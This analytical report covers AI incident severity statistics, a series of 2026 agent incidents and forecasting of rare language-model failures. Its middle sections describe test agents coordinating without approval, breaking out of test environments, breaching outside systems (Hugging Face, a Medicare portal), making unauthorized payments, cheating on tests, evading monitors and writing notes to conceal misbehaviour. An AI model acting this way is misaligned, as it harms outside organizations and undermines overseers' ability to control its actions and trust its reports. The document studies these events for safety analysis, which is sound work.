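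Abraham and colleagues graded 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles by their impact on national security. They rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor and three as substantial, so 96% were in the bottom two levels. The three substantial cases were a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were therefore rated as minor or negligible, although a single death is enough for level 3 on the physical scale.

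Human graders have had trouble too. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* covers 100 early incidents, each graded independently by two people from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They rated 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, six as severe and 16 as unclear, which leaves at most one at the top level, "critical". Eight of the incidents killed someone, so at least one fatal incident was graded either below severe or as unclear, even though the definition of "severe" includes a small number of deaths. The scale also gives a near miss the grade of the harm that almost happened. This helps people find precursors, but it means the distribution of grades is not the distribution of actual harm.

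### Why ranks do not give a tail exponent

Suppose 1,000 incidents are at severity level 1 or above, 100 are at level 2 or above, ten are at level 3 or above, and one is at level 4. If each level means ten times the harm of the one below, the tail exponent a is 1. If each level means a hundred times the harm, a is 0.5, and incidents a million times worse than the smallest are 1,000 times as common as in the first case. If each level adds the same amount of harm, the tail is exponential. The counts are the same in all three cases, so a tail exponent can't be calculated from severity ranks alone, as was also true of the accident triangle.

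Abraham and colleagues had to choose their own numerical weights for the severity levels to look for a trend in severity, and gave the first four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. The number of vehicle incidents showed no trend (p = 0.78), but the weighted total seemed to rise (p = 0.08). Different weights could have strengthened or removed that rise.

When severity levels have numerical limits, an analyst can estimate the tail exponent from the counts alone, but only if the grades are right. Taken literally, the tracker's financial grades put at most 332 incidents above $10,000 and ten above $100 billion, a threshold ten million times higher. Those counts imply an exponent of about 0.2, which means a far heavier tail than that of wars or nuclear accidents. The exponent rises to about 0.36 if nine of the ten are errors, and the top level gives no estimate if all ten are.

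Combining different kinds of harm makes this worse. Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in every category, so level 4 for privacy may be much more or less severe than level 4 for physical harm. Grading each incident by its worst category would therefore mix incompatible scales.

### A power law in news coverage

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to search news archives, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 AI incidents. It measured the size of an incident by the number of news reports about it, and found a power-law tail with a density exponent of 2.53, so a = 1.53. This exponent describes attention, so it is not the missing exponent for severity. An embarrassing mistake by a famous chatbot can get more coverage than a death caused by an obscure hospital system.

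Estimating harm from attention would require knowing how the two are related. If the number of reports grew with the square root of the number of deaths, an exponent of 1.53 for reports would mean an exponent of 0.77 for deaths. If reports grew with the square of the number of deaths, the exponent for deaths would be about 3.1. If coverage depended mainly on how famous the company was, we could infer nothing about deaths from the exponent for reports.

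Even as a measure of attention, the tail may partly reflect how the software grouped reports. About 1,900 incidents had more than 20 reports. If a power law with a = 1.53 held above that point, roughly 90 of them should have had more than 151 reports, but the largest had exactly 151. For each report, the software looked up the 150 most similar ones by each of two measures, and it grouped reports only if every one matched all the others, so an incident with thousands of reports could not have formed a single group. The search limit may well have cut off the tail at 151 (one report plus 150 matches), although the two searches together could return more than 150 matches.

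The number of reports in an incident depends heavily on the grouping rule. When Zhang and colleagues tried adding a report to a group if it matched any one member, they got a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports.

### How the record bends the tail

Even if every database recorded deaths and financial losses, the cases in it would be a biased sample. Some biases make the tail look heavier than it is, and others make it look thinner.

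Press selection usually makes the tail look heavier, because journalists are more likely to cover a death than a wrong refund. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5, and the chance that an incident reaches the database grows with the square root of the harm, from 1% for one unit to 100% for 10,000 units. The recorded exponent is then about 1 for incidents below 10,000 units, and an analyst who extrapolates from that exponent to larger incidents will overestimate how common the largest ones are.

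Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California have to report every collision within ten days, which allows a rare check on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, but the database never had more than four incidents. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but vehicle incidents in the database rose slightly amid the press coverage. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes crashes outside California and cars with a human driver in charge.

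**Unreported small incidents** are less of a problem if they are missing only below a known size. An analyst can fit the tail above that size, as Wheatley and colleagues did for nuclear accidents, and still get the right exponent. But large incidents will make up too large a share of the database. If one incident in 1,000 is a disaster and the database misses 90% of the rest, disasters will be about one in 100 recorded incidents. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because businesses have reason to hide embarrassing losses. If they hide large ones, the recorded tail is too thin.

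**Duplicates** probably make the tail look heavier. In a test against 351 known incidents, RiskNet's software produced 476 groups. Incidents with many reports offer more chances for a split, and if each duplicate carries the full death toll, the largest events are counted more than once. (In RiskNet itself, splitting makes the tail thinner, because each piece has fewer reports.)

**Disputed attribution to AI** can make the tail look heavier or lighter, and a single decision can change the estimate a lot. The MIT data include a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew, with a physical grade of 4. The date and victims match the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX. Many people would not call that software AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Suppose 20 other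 fatal incidents give a tail exponent of 2, using one death as the threshold. Adding this crash lowers the exponent to about 1.4 and raises the estimated share of fatal incidents that kill at least 1,000 people from one in a million to about one in 14,000.

Diffuse harms are mostly missing from these databases, which makes the tail look thinner. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for deciding which incidents deserve international attention. One case involved the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual deepfake images an hour. They suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5, but that millions together would rate 4 or 5. Yet the case did not reach level 4 in any single category when they applied numerical criteria. The scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity,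 and no way to add up different kinds of harm.

Another of their cases was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A database cannot simply record this as one incident with 500,000 victims, because many of those people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. It is also hard to tell which conversations made the symptoms worse.

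Pooling incidents from different years is misleading when exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, is growing fast. Suppose the harm from an incident follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 in the first year and 10 in the second, with the same number of incidents in each year. In the pooled record, about one incident in 300 exceeds 50, compared with about one in 8,900 under a single exponential with the same overall average. The pooled record therefore looks heavy-tailed, although neither year's distribution was. Pooling also understates the current danger, because one incident in 150 exceeds 50 in the second year.

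### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to correct for exposure by building a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their index of incidents averages four series, each measured relative to its earliest usable value:

- frontier AI cases in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits over such systems
- moderation figures from OpenAI
- account bans and child-safety reports from Anthropic

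The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which has double weight. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about 20% of its starting value. Leaving out any one series gives a figure between 11% and 31%.

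The direction of the change is therefore fairly robust to the choice of series, but it is unclear what the ratio measures. Account bans and removed content include harm that the companies prevented, and both rise when a company looks harder for misuse. Usage may also be inflated, because newer models process much more text to answer the same question. The only comparison that uses one company's data for both parts of the ratio shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual data points are too few to establish a trend.

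A falling ratio also does not mean that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is falling. If the true number of incidents grew as fast as the index and the catastrophic share stayed the same, that risk would be nearly four times as high in 2025 as in 2023. The ratio does not show whether that share has changed.

For that, Trout and colleagues rely on their argument that tails are thickening, which rests mostly on the progression from a chatbot's invented refund policy to wrongful-death suits. People had died in AI incidents well before 2022, including in the Tesla and Uber crashes, so the progression reflects language models taking on more consequential work. It also compares a refund that a company had to pay with damages that plaintiffs are still seeking.

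Trout and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that AI capabilities are improving faster than reliability, and they note that Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This evidence makes larger losses more plausible, but it concerns what AI systems could do, not losses that have occurred. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

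They also have a commercial interest. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which analyzed the incidents and usage, and the co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. A falling incident rate suggests that insurers can cover AI profitably, and growing worst-case losses give businesses a reason to buy insurance. However, the report describes its methods and their weaknesses in detail, and other co-authors work at universities and AI companies.

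### What a usable record would contain

To estimate a severity distribution, analysts need incident records that give harm in natural units, such as deaths, injuries and dollars, with a range where the figure is uncertain. The records also need to include how confident investigators are that AI caused the harm. Analysts could then fit the tail with and without the doubtful cases, as Cirillo and Taleb did with disputed death tolls in old wars.

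Companies would have to report all incidents above a stated size, so that coverage did not depend on journalists. They would also have to report exposure, meaning how much their systems were used. California's rules for autonomous vehicles come close to this. Companies report their collisions and the miles they drive, so analysts can calculate a collision rate. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles might be the number of runs or hours of work, broken down by the type of task and what the agent had access to.

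The record would also need a consistent rule for what counts as one incident. EU rules require financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI. Recording both the individual events and the links between them would be better still, because analysts could then see how much the tail depends on how events are grouped.

Each entry should also identify the mechanism. Of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data, 567 involved malicious actors and 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. A tail fitted to all of them would mix fraud with malfunctions, and neither is necessarily a good guide to loss of control. Mylius told TIME that grouping technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles makes trends very hard to see.

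Slow, widespread harms need a different kind of record. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring their rates, much as banks do with fraud losses, and investigating when a rate rises abnormally. AI companies would first have to agree on definitions, since each now measures psychological harm in its own way.

Finally, the record would have to include near misses, along with which safeguards failed and which worked. Current law does not require developers to report many near misses. As Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53, a developer must report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even without confirmed harm, but they have no general duty to report an agent that escapes and does no damage. The public therefore learns of most such cases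 only when companies disclose them.

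## Agent incidents disclosed by AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many more cases of agents acting outside their instructions. These incidents come closest to the loss of control that many people fear, but most of them did little or no harm, as far as anyone knows.

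### What the agents reached and who found out

| Incident | What the agents got into | Known harm | Time until OpenAI noticed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, accounts at four other companies, and an OpenAI research cluster | Loss of a limited amount of private data | 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki, May–June | A disused public wiki and a few other sites | A moderator's time | Apparently about four weeks | Outside researchers |
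| Medicare portal, June | An Australian government statistics service | No known loss of personal data | Up to 54 days | Australia's prime minister |
| 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October | Various, including a government website and a cryptocurrency wallet | Unauthorized downloads and a payment, among others | Often months | OpenAI |

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a very hard cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline, but they exchanged messages, got onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. According to a Reuters report carried by Calcalist, the agents also compromised four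 accounts at four other companies.

None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

One of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize how significant this was. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but was not running them on this test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

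OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They made about 18,000 posts in total, including those on other sites. The agents used the wiki to share answers to test questions. They began on 24 May and stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared there. The timing suggests someone at the company knew by then, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say when it found out. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective told the public on 4 September, 103 days after the first post.

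In the Medicare case, an agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Australia's public health insurance on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, though the agent did retrieve non-public data. The prime minister announced the breach two weeks after the email (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other Australian government systems might also be compromised,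 according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 published cases date from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The AI Incident Database also lists a case in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server.

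### What the larger numbers count

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure and several others from 2026 each measure something different.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | Reports that OpenAI chose to publish, some of which cover many events |
| About 18,000 | Posts by agents in the wiki incident |
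| Tens of thousands | Episodes under investigation in September, including failed attempts |
| More than 300 in July | Reports on the social network X of AI systems escaping their users' control |
| 19 in 122 test runs | Unauthorized actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in its own tests |

The episodes Mills describes include attempts to bypass monitors and escape test environments, in ordinary use as well as in testing. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Mills' sources said most episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, asked about the remaining episodes in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026).

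A count of 10,000 escape attempts reflects the amount of testing as much as the models' behavior. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, in which escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. Mills' sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

The July figure comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The figure was almost double June's, and the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most of the incidents did no significant harm. Because the observatory relies on public posts, its count can rise when more people use agents or when news coverage, such as the Hugging Face story that broke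 in July, prompts them to post about bad experiences.

Only a few of the counts come with a measure of exposure. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 runs, or about 16 per 100 runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its models had reached systems at three outside organizations, or one organization per 47,000 sessions, according to Adaptive Security's *AI Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI Slipped Their Leash*. The two rates differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they measure different events in different tests. An unauthorized action on the live internet can fall far short of getting into another organization's systems.

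Adding the numbers would count some events twice and mix units. Suppose an analyst has 20 incidents, of which one is serious and another is the wiki. The serious share is 5%. If the analyst instead counts each of the 18,000 wiki posts as an incident, the share falls to about one in 18,000, although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split may reflect what each company had published more than whose agents behaved worse. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own evaluations, but included only those it found most interesting.

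### What OpenAI decides to disclose

OpenAI treated the wiki incident as research and the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, so it announced only the breach promptly. After outside researchers exposed the wiki incident, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It published the rules on 16 September, along with the first six cases.

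Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for review by safety and alignment staff, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

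OpenAI's disclosure rules select cases by behaviour, whether or not they caused harm. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the rules cover unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its usual constraints, and OpenAI found 27 examples. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, judged none of the six as serious as the Hugging Face incident.

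This helps find precursors, but it makes the published cases a poor sample for estimating severity. A single report can cover one payment or dozens of notes. Incidents that affect outsiders are probably more harmful on average, and they take the slower track, so the published record will tend to lack the worst recent cases. The deadlines also don't shorten the time OpenAI takes to find cases, which was months for many of them. And since the rules are voluntary, nobody outside the company can tell how many cases it left out.

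### Legal thresholds and near misses

European rules mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that 18,000 posts on a disused wiki fit neither category well. Any required reports go to regulators, not to the public.

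Gomez and colleagues find a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, whose four categories of "serious incident" all require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Their procedure has eight criteria, two of which apply before any harm is done. One triggers immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a model, someone steals its weights, or the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox. The other criterion triggers a lower-level alert after a near miss that reveals a weakness other systems may share.

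Gomez and colleagues give Moltbook, a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed, as their example of a near miss. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5, and say it could have been 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first.

Under these criteria, the Hugging Face incident would probably qualify for immediate escalation, since agents took over parts of their developer's own infrastructure. The wiki is harder to classify because the agents were communicating in ways OpenAI had not approved, but OpenAI could presumably have ended the tests at any time. Gomez and colleagues gave only an alert to a case in which an agent publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its code, even though they classed it as loss of control.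 Whether an incident qualifies for immediate escalation therefore depends heavily on how much control the developer has to lose.

### Harm done and harm that was possible

OpenAI's ratings appear to depend more on what an agent could access than on the harm it caused. Of the four cases published in mid-October, OpenAI rated the hospital-data case "critical" but not the case in which a model spent cryptocurrency.

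The table ranks five incidents by each standard, and the rankings are rough judgements. It includes reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted developers' files and entire databases (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026).

| Incident | Rank by known harm | Rank by possible harm | What limited the possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted databases | 1 | 3 | What each user had let the model access |
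| Hugging Face | 2 | 1 | Mainly what the agents were trying to do |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 3 | 5 | The balance of the wallet |
| Medicare portal | 4 | 2 | Whether the portal led to more sensitive systems |
| German wiki | 5 | 4 | The site had few readers and nothing valuable |

The Hugging Face incident would rank first on both lists if the cost of the response counted as harm. OpenAI responded by delaying its largest training runs and moving staff to security work, much as regulators ordered expensive upgrades after Three Mile Island.

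Actual damage and possible damage can have very different tails. Suppose 1,000 incidents each do at least $10,000 of damage, and the damage follows a power law with a = 2. The chance that any of them does at least $1 million of damage is about one in ten. Suppose also that the agent's access would have allowed 100 times as much damage in 9% of the incidents, and 10,000 times as much in another 1%. Measured by possible damage, about 100 incidents reach $1 million and about ten reach $100 million. The number of incidents falls only tenfold for each hundredfold increase in possible damage, so a is about 0.5.

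One weakness of measuring possible harm is that almost any incident could have been a disaster if enough else had gone wrong. Analysts need a rule for how far a hypothetical outcome can depart from what happened. They could ask what the agent could have done with the access it already had or, as in nuclear precursor analysis, how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. The probability matters a great deal. In the example above, a possible loss of $100 million with a one in 10,000 chance adds only $10,000 to the expected damage, no more than the smallest loss that actually occurred.

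The agents in the Hugging Face incident had administrator access at two companies and used it to look for test answers. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely they were to do something worse. That probability depends on their goals, which an event tree built from failure rates does not capture.

### The incidents as the lower part of one tail

There is decent evidence that the Hugging Face incident grew out of milder misbehaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, two months before the intrusion. The wiki agents were also pooling answers to tests. They did far less harm than the agents in the Hugging Face incident, perhaps largely because of what they could access.

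Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in an essay quoted by Forlini that when a grading program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes similar cheating more likely. If so, the same process produces small cheats and large intrusions, as the one-tail model requires, and the rate of small cheats is evidence about the rate of intrusions. The Loss of Control Observatory found that a growing share of its reports involve serious deception, which also fits a continuous range of severity, although its sample is not random.

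Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, according to Mills, because the company was testing an unreleased model in unusual conditions and has since improved its controls. Some of OpenAI's data supports this view. On the same cybersecurity test, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But ordinary use could easily involve 1,000 times as many runs as testing does, and then a hundredfold lower rate would still produce ten times as many break-ins. On the other hand, few users give their agents impossible hacking problems. The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents to expect outside the laboratory.

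Many security experts blame the incidents on poor precautions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Michigan Public (*Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026) that such incidents are preventable and that OpenAI could have asked the agent itself to look for weaknesses in its test environment. Other researchers and executives told Mills they had limited confidence that companies could anticipate everything a persistent agent might try. If the first group is right, better precautions would make incidents of every size rarer, and the future danger would be lower than the 2026 record suggests.

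### What the incidents leave untested

The same record fits the two-population model about equally well. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents disclosed by early August as trying to complete their tests "rather than going completely rogue". We could learn a lot about overeager agents from tens of thousands of such episodes and still learn almost nothing about an AI that behaves well until it can take power. The agents at Hugging Face did not wait for a better moment, and they had no obvious use for power beyond passing a test.

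Some of the cases involve concealment. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to be "transparent only if asked", and OpenAI says the model did this many times to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. Hiding a plan to take over would be far more serious, but it would require the same habit of concealment.

Hubinger forecast in 2020 that there would be no obvious real-world harm from a deployed model trying to evade detection, and that forecast has not clearly failed. OpenAI had not deployed the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 was in public use when it deleted people's databases, but nothing in the reports suggests that it was trying to deceive them. The closest cases are in the observatory's collection, where users say that AI systems impersonated them to approve the systems' own requests. If those reports are accurate, they fit Shah's prediction of small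 deceptions better than Hubinger's forecast, though most of the incidents did no significant harm.

The Hugging Face incident also gives some evidence on Hubinger's expectation that copies of a model would all act together. Many cooperated, and one dropped its objections to an unauthorized step when another agent posted "GO". But others refused to take part on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents this divided would find it harder to keep a plan secret, though agents with a shared goal might behave differently.

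More fundamentally, an AI good at hiding would not appear in the record. OpenAI found many of its cases by reviewing what its agents had written and done, which works best on agents that write down their plans. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. The two groups had also investigated the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI limited the scope of that investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited an investigation this way after a crash (Fortune, 2026).

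The two-population model would gain strong support from logs showing that an agent recognized a chance to escape, decided it was too early, and went back to work. An agent that did this would cause no harm and break no rule, so the episode could easily be missing from every count of incidents, including OpenAI's.

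## Forecasting an AI model's worst behaviour from its ordinary behaviour

Researchers can check small forecasts of a language model's worst behaviour against the outcome, which nobody can do for a similar forecast of an AI catastrophe. For example, they might test a model on 1,000 inputs, estimate how it will respond to the worst of 100,000, and then run all 100,000. These forecasts are often right to within a factor of ten, but they can be badly wrong when the larger set contains a kind of input that the smaller one lacked.

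### Scoring inputs that caused no trouble

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request for help with a chemical weapon might bring 9,999 refusals and one useful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. This gives them information even about inputs that have never caused a failure, much as nuclear analysts calculate the chance that a harmless event would have led to core damage.

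Their forecast has four steps.

1. Estimate p for every input in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score has a rarity of about one in 1,000, and the tenth highest about one in 100.
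4. Fit a straight line and extend it. The score at a rarity of one in a million is the forecast for the riskiest of a million inputs.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the riskiest has p = 0.001, the tenth riskiest has p = 0.00001, and the scores between them lie on a straight line.

| Rarity | −ln p | Score | p | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11.5 | −2.44 | 0.00001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
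| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | −1.42 | 0.016 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | −0.91 | 0.083 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | −0.40 | 0.22 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 0.51 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by 0.6. The riskiest of a million inputs should therefore produce the behaviour about 22% of the time. Sending each of the 1,000 test inputs once would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing the behaviour at all. Sending each of the million once should produce eight or nine bad responses, about one of them from the ten riskiest inputs.

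The method assumes that the share of inputs above a given score falls exponentially at the top end. Extreme-value theory gives some support for this, because for a large class of distributions the highest of many draws approximately follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by a loose analogy with how a model's errors shrink with more training, so the forecasts' accuracy is a better argument for that choice.

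### How often the forecasts were right

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent deployment. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer containing a key fact, because this takes little computation. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

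The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If 72% missed by less than one order, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the forecast and true probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average. Forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in 100,000 hardly matters for a single request, but it would matter a lot over billions of requests.

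The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, 72% of the forecasts were too low, so the typical inputs were a poor guide to the extreme ones.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one of two options meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and they varied its background instructions in 100,000 ways. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the bad option more likely than the other, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

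In these experiments the deployment was at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, and the inputs for both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of inputs, but checking that would be far too expensive.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied extreme-value forecasting to responses that another model judged harmful, and also reported accurate predictions for new requests. They estimated p, the probability that a request produces a harmful response, with less computation by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. They also found that an innocent rewording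 could change p by several orders of magnitude.

### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical forecast was between 5 and 246 times too low. The error showed no trend with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

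In one case illustrated in the paper, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). This case was chosen because its error was large, the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into three parts to explain how both results can occur.

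Part of the forecast error is noise from random sampling, which remains even if the tail is straight. The method treats the highest of 44 scores as a one-in-45 event. On a logarithmic scale, such a score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted scores rise too steeply with rarity and the forecast tends to be too high. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the average forecast on a straight tail is as high as it should be for about 2,400 deployment prompts. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model.

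Forecasts can also miss because the trend is curved. A straight line gives a forecast that is too low if scores rise faster and faster as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. Both can happen with the same model. For Qwen3-0.6B, on a broader set of toxic or flagged prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, when forecasting for ten times as many deployment prompts in each case. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores Schwarzer and Niekum examined on real conversations. They suspect that some scores level off near an upper limit that the test does not reach, though their checks could not confirm this.

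The third part comes from a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If this kind makes up a fraction ε of all inputs, a test of m inputs misses it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and a deployment of n inputs includes it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For example, a model safer than the one in the table might have a fitted line that gives p = 0.00008 for the riskiest of a million inputs. If one input in 100,000 uses a trick that works almost every time, the million inputs include about ten of these, but a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including none. The true worst case is then close to 1, more than 10,000 times the forecast, even if the line fits the test scores perfectly.

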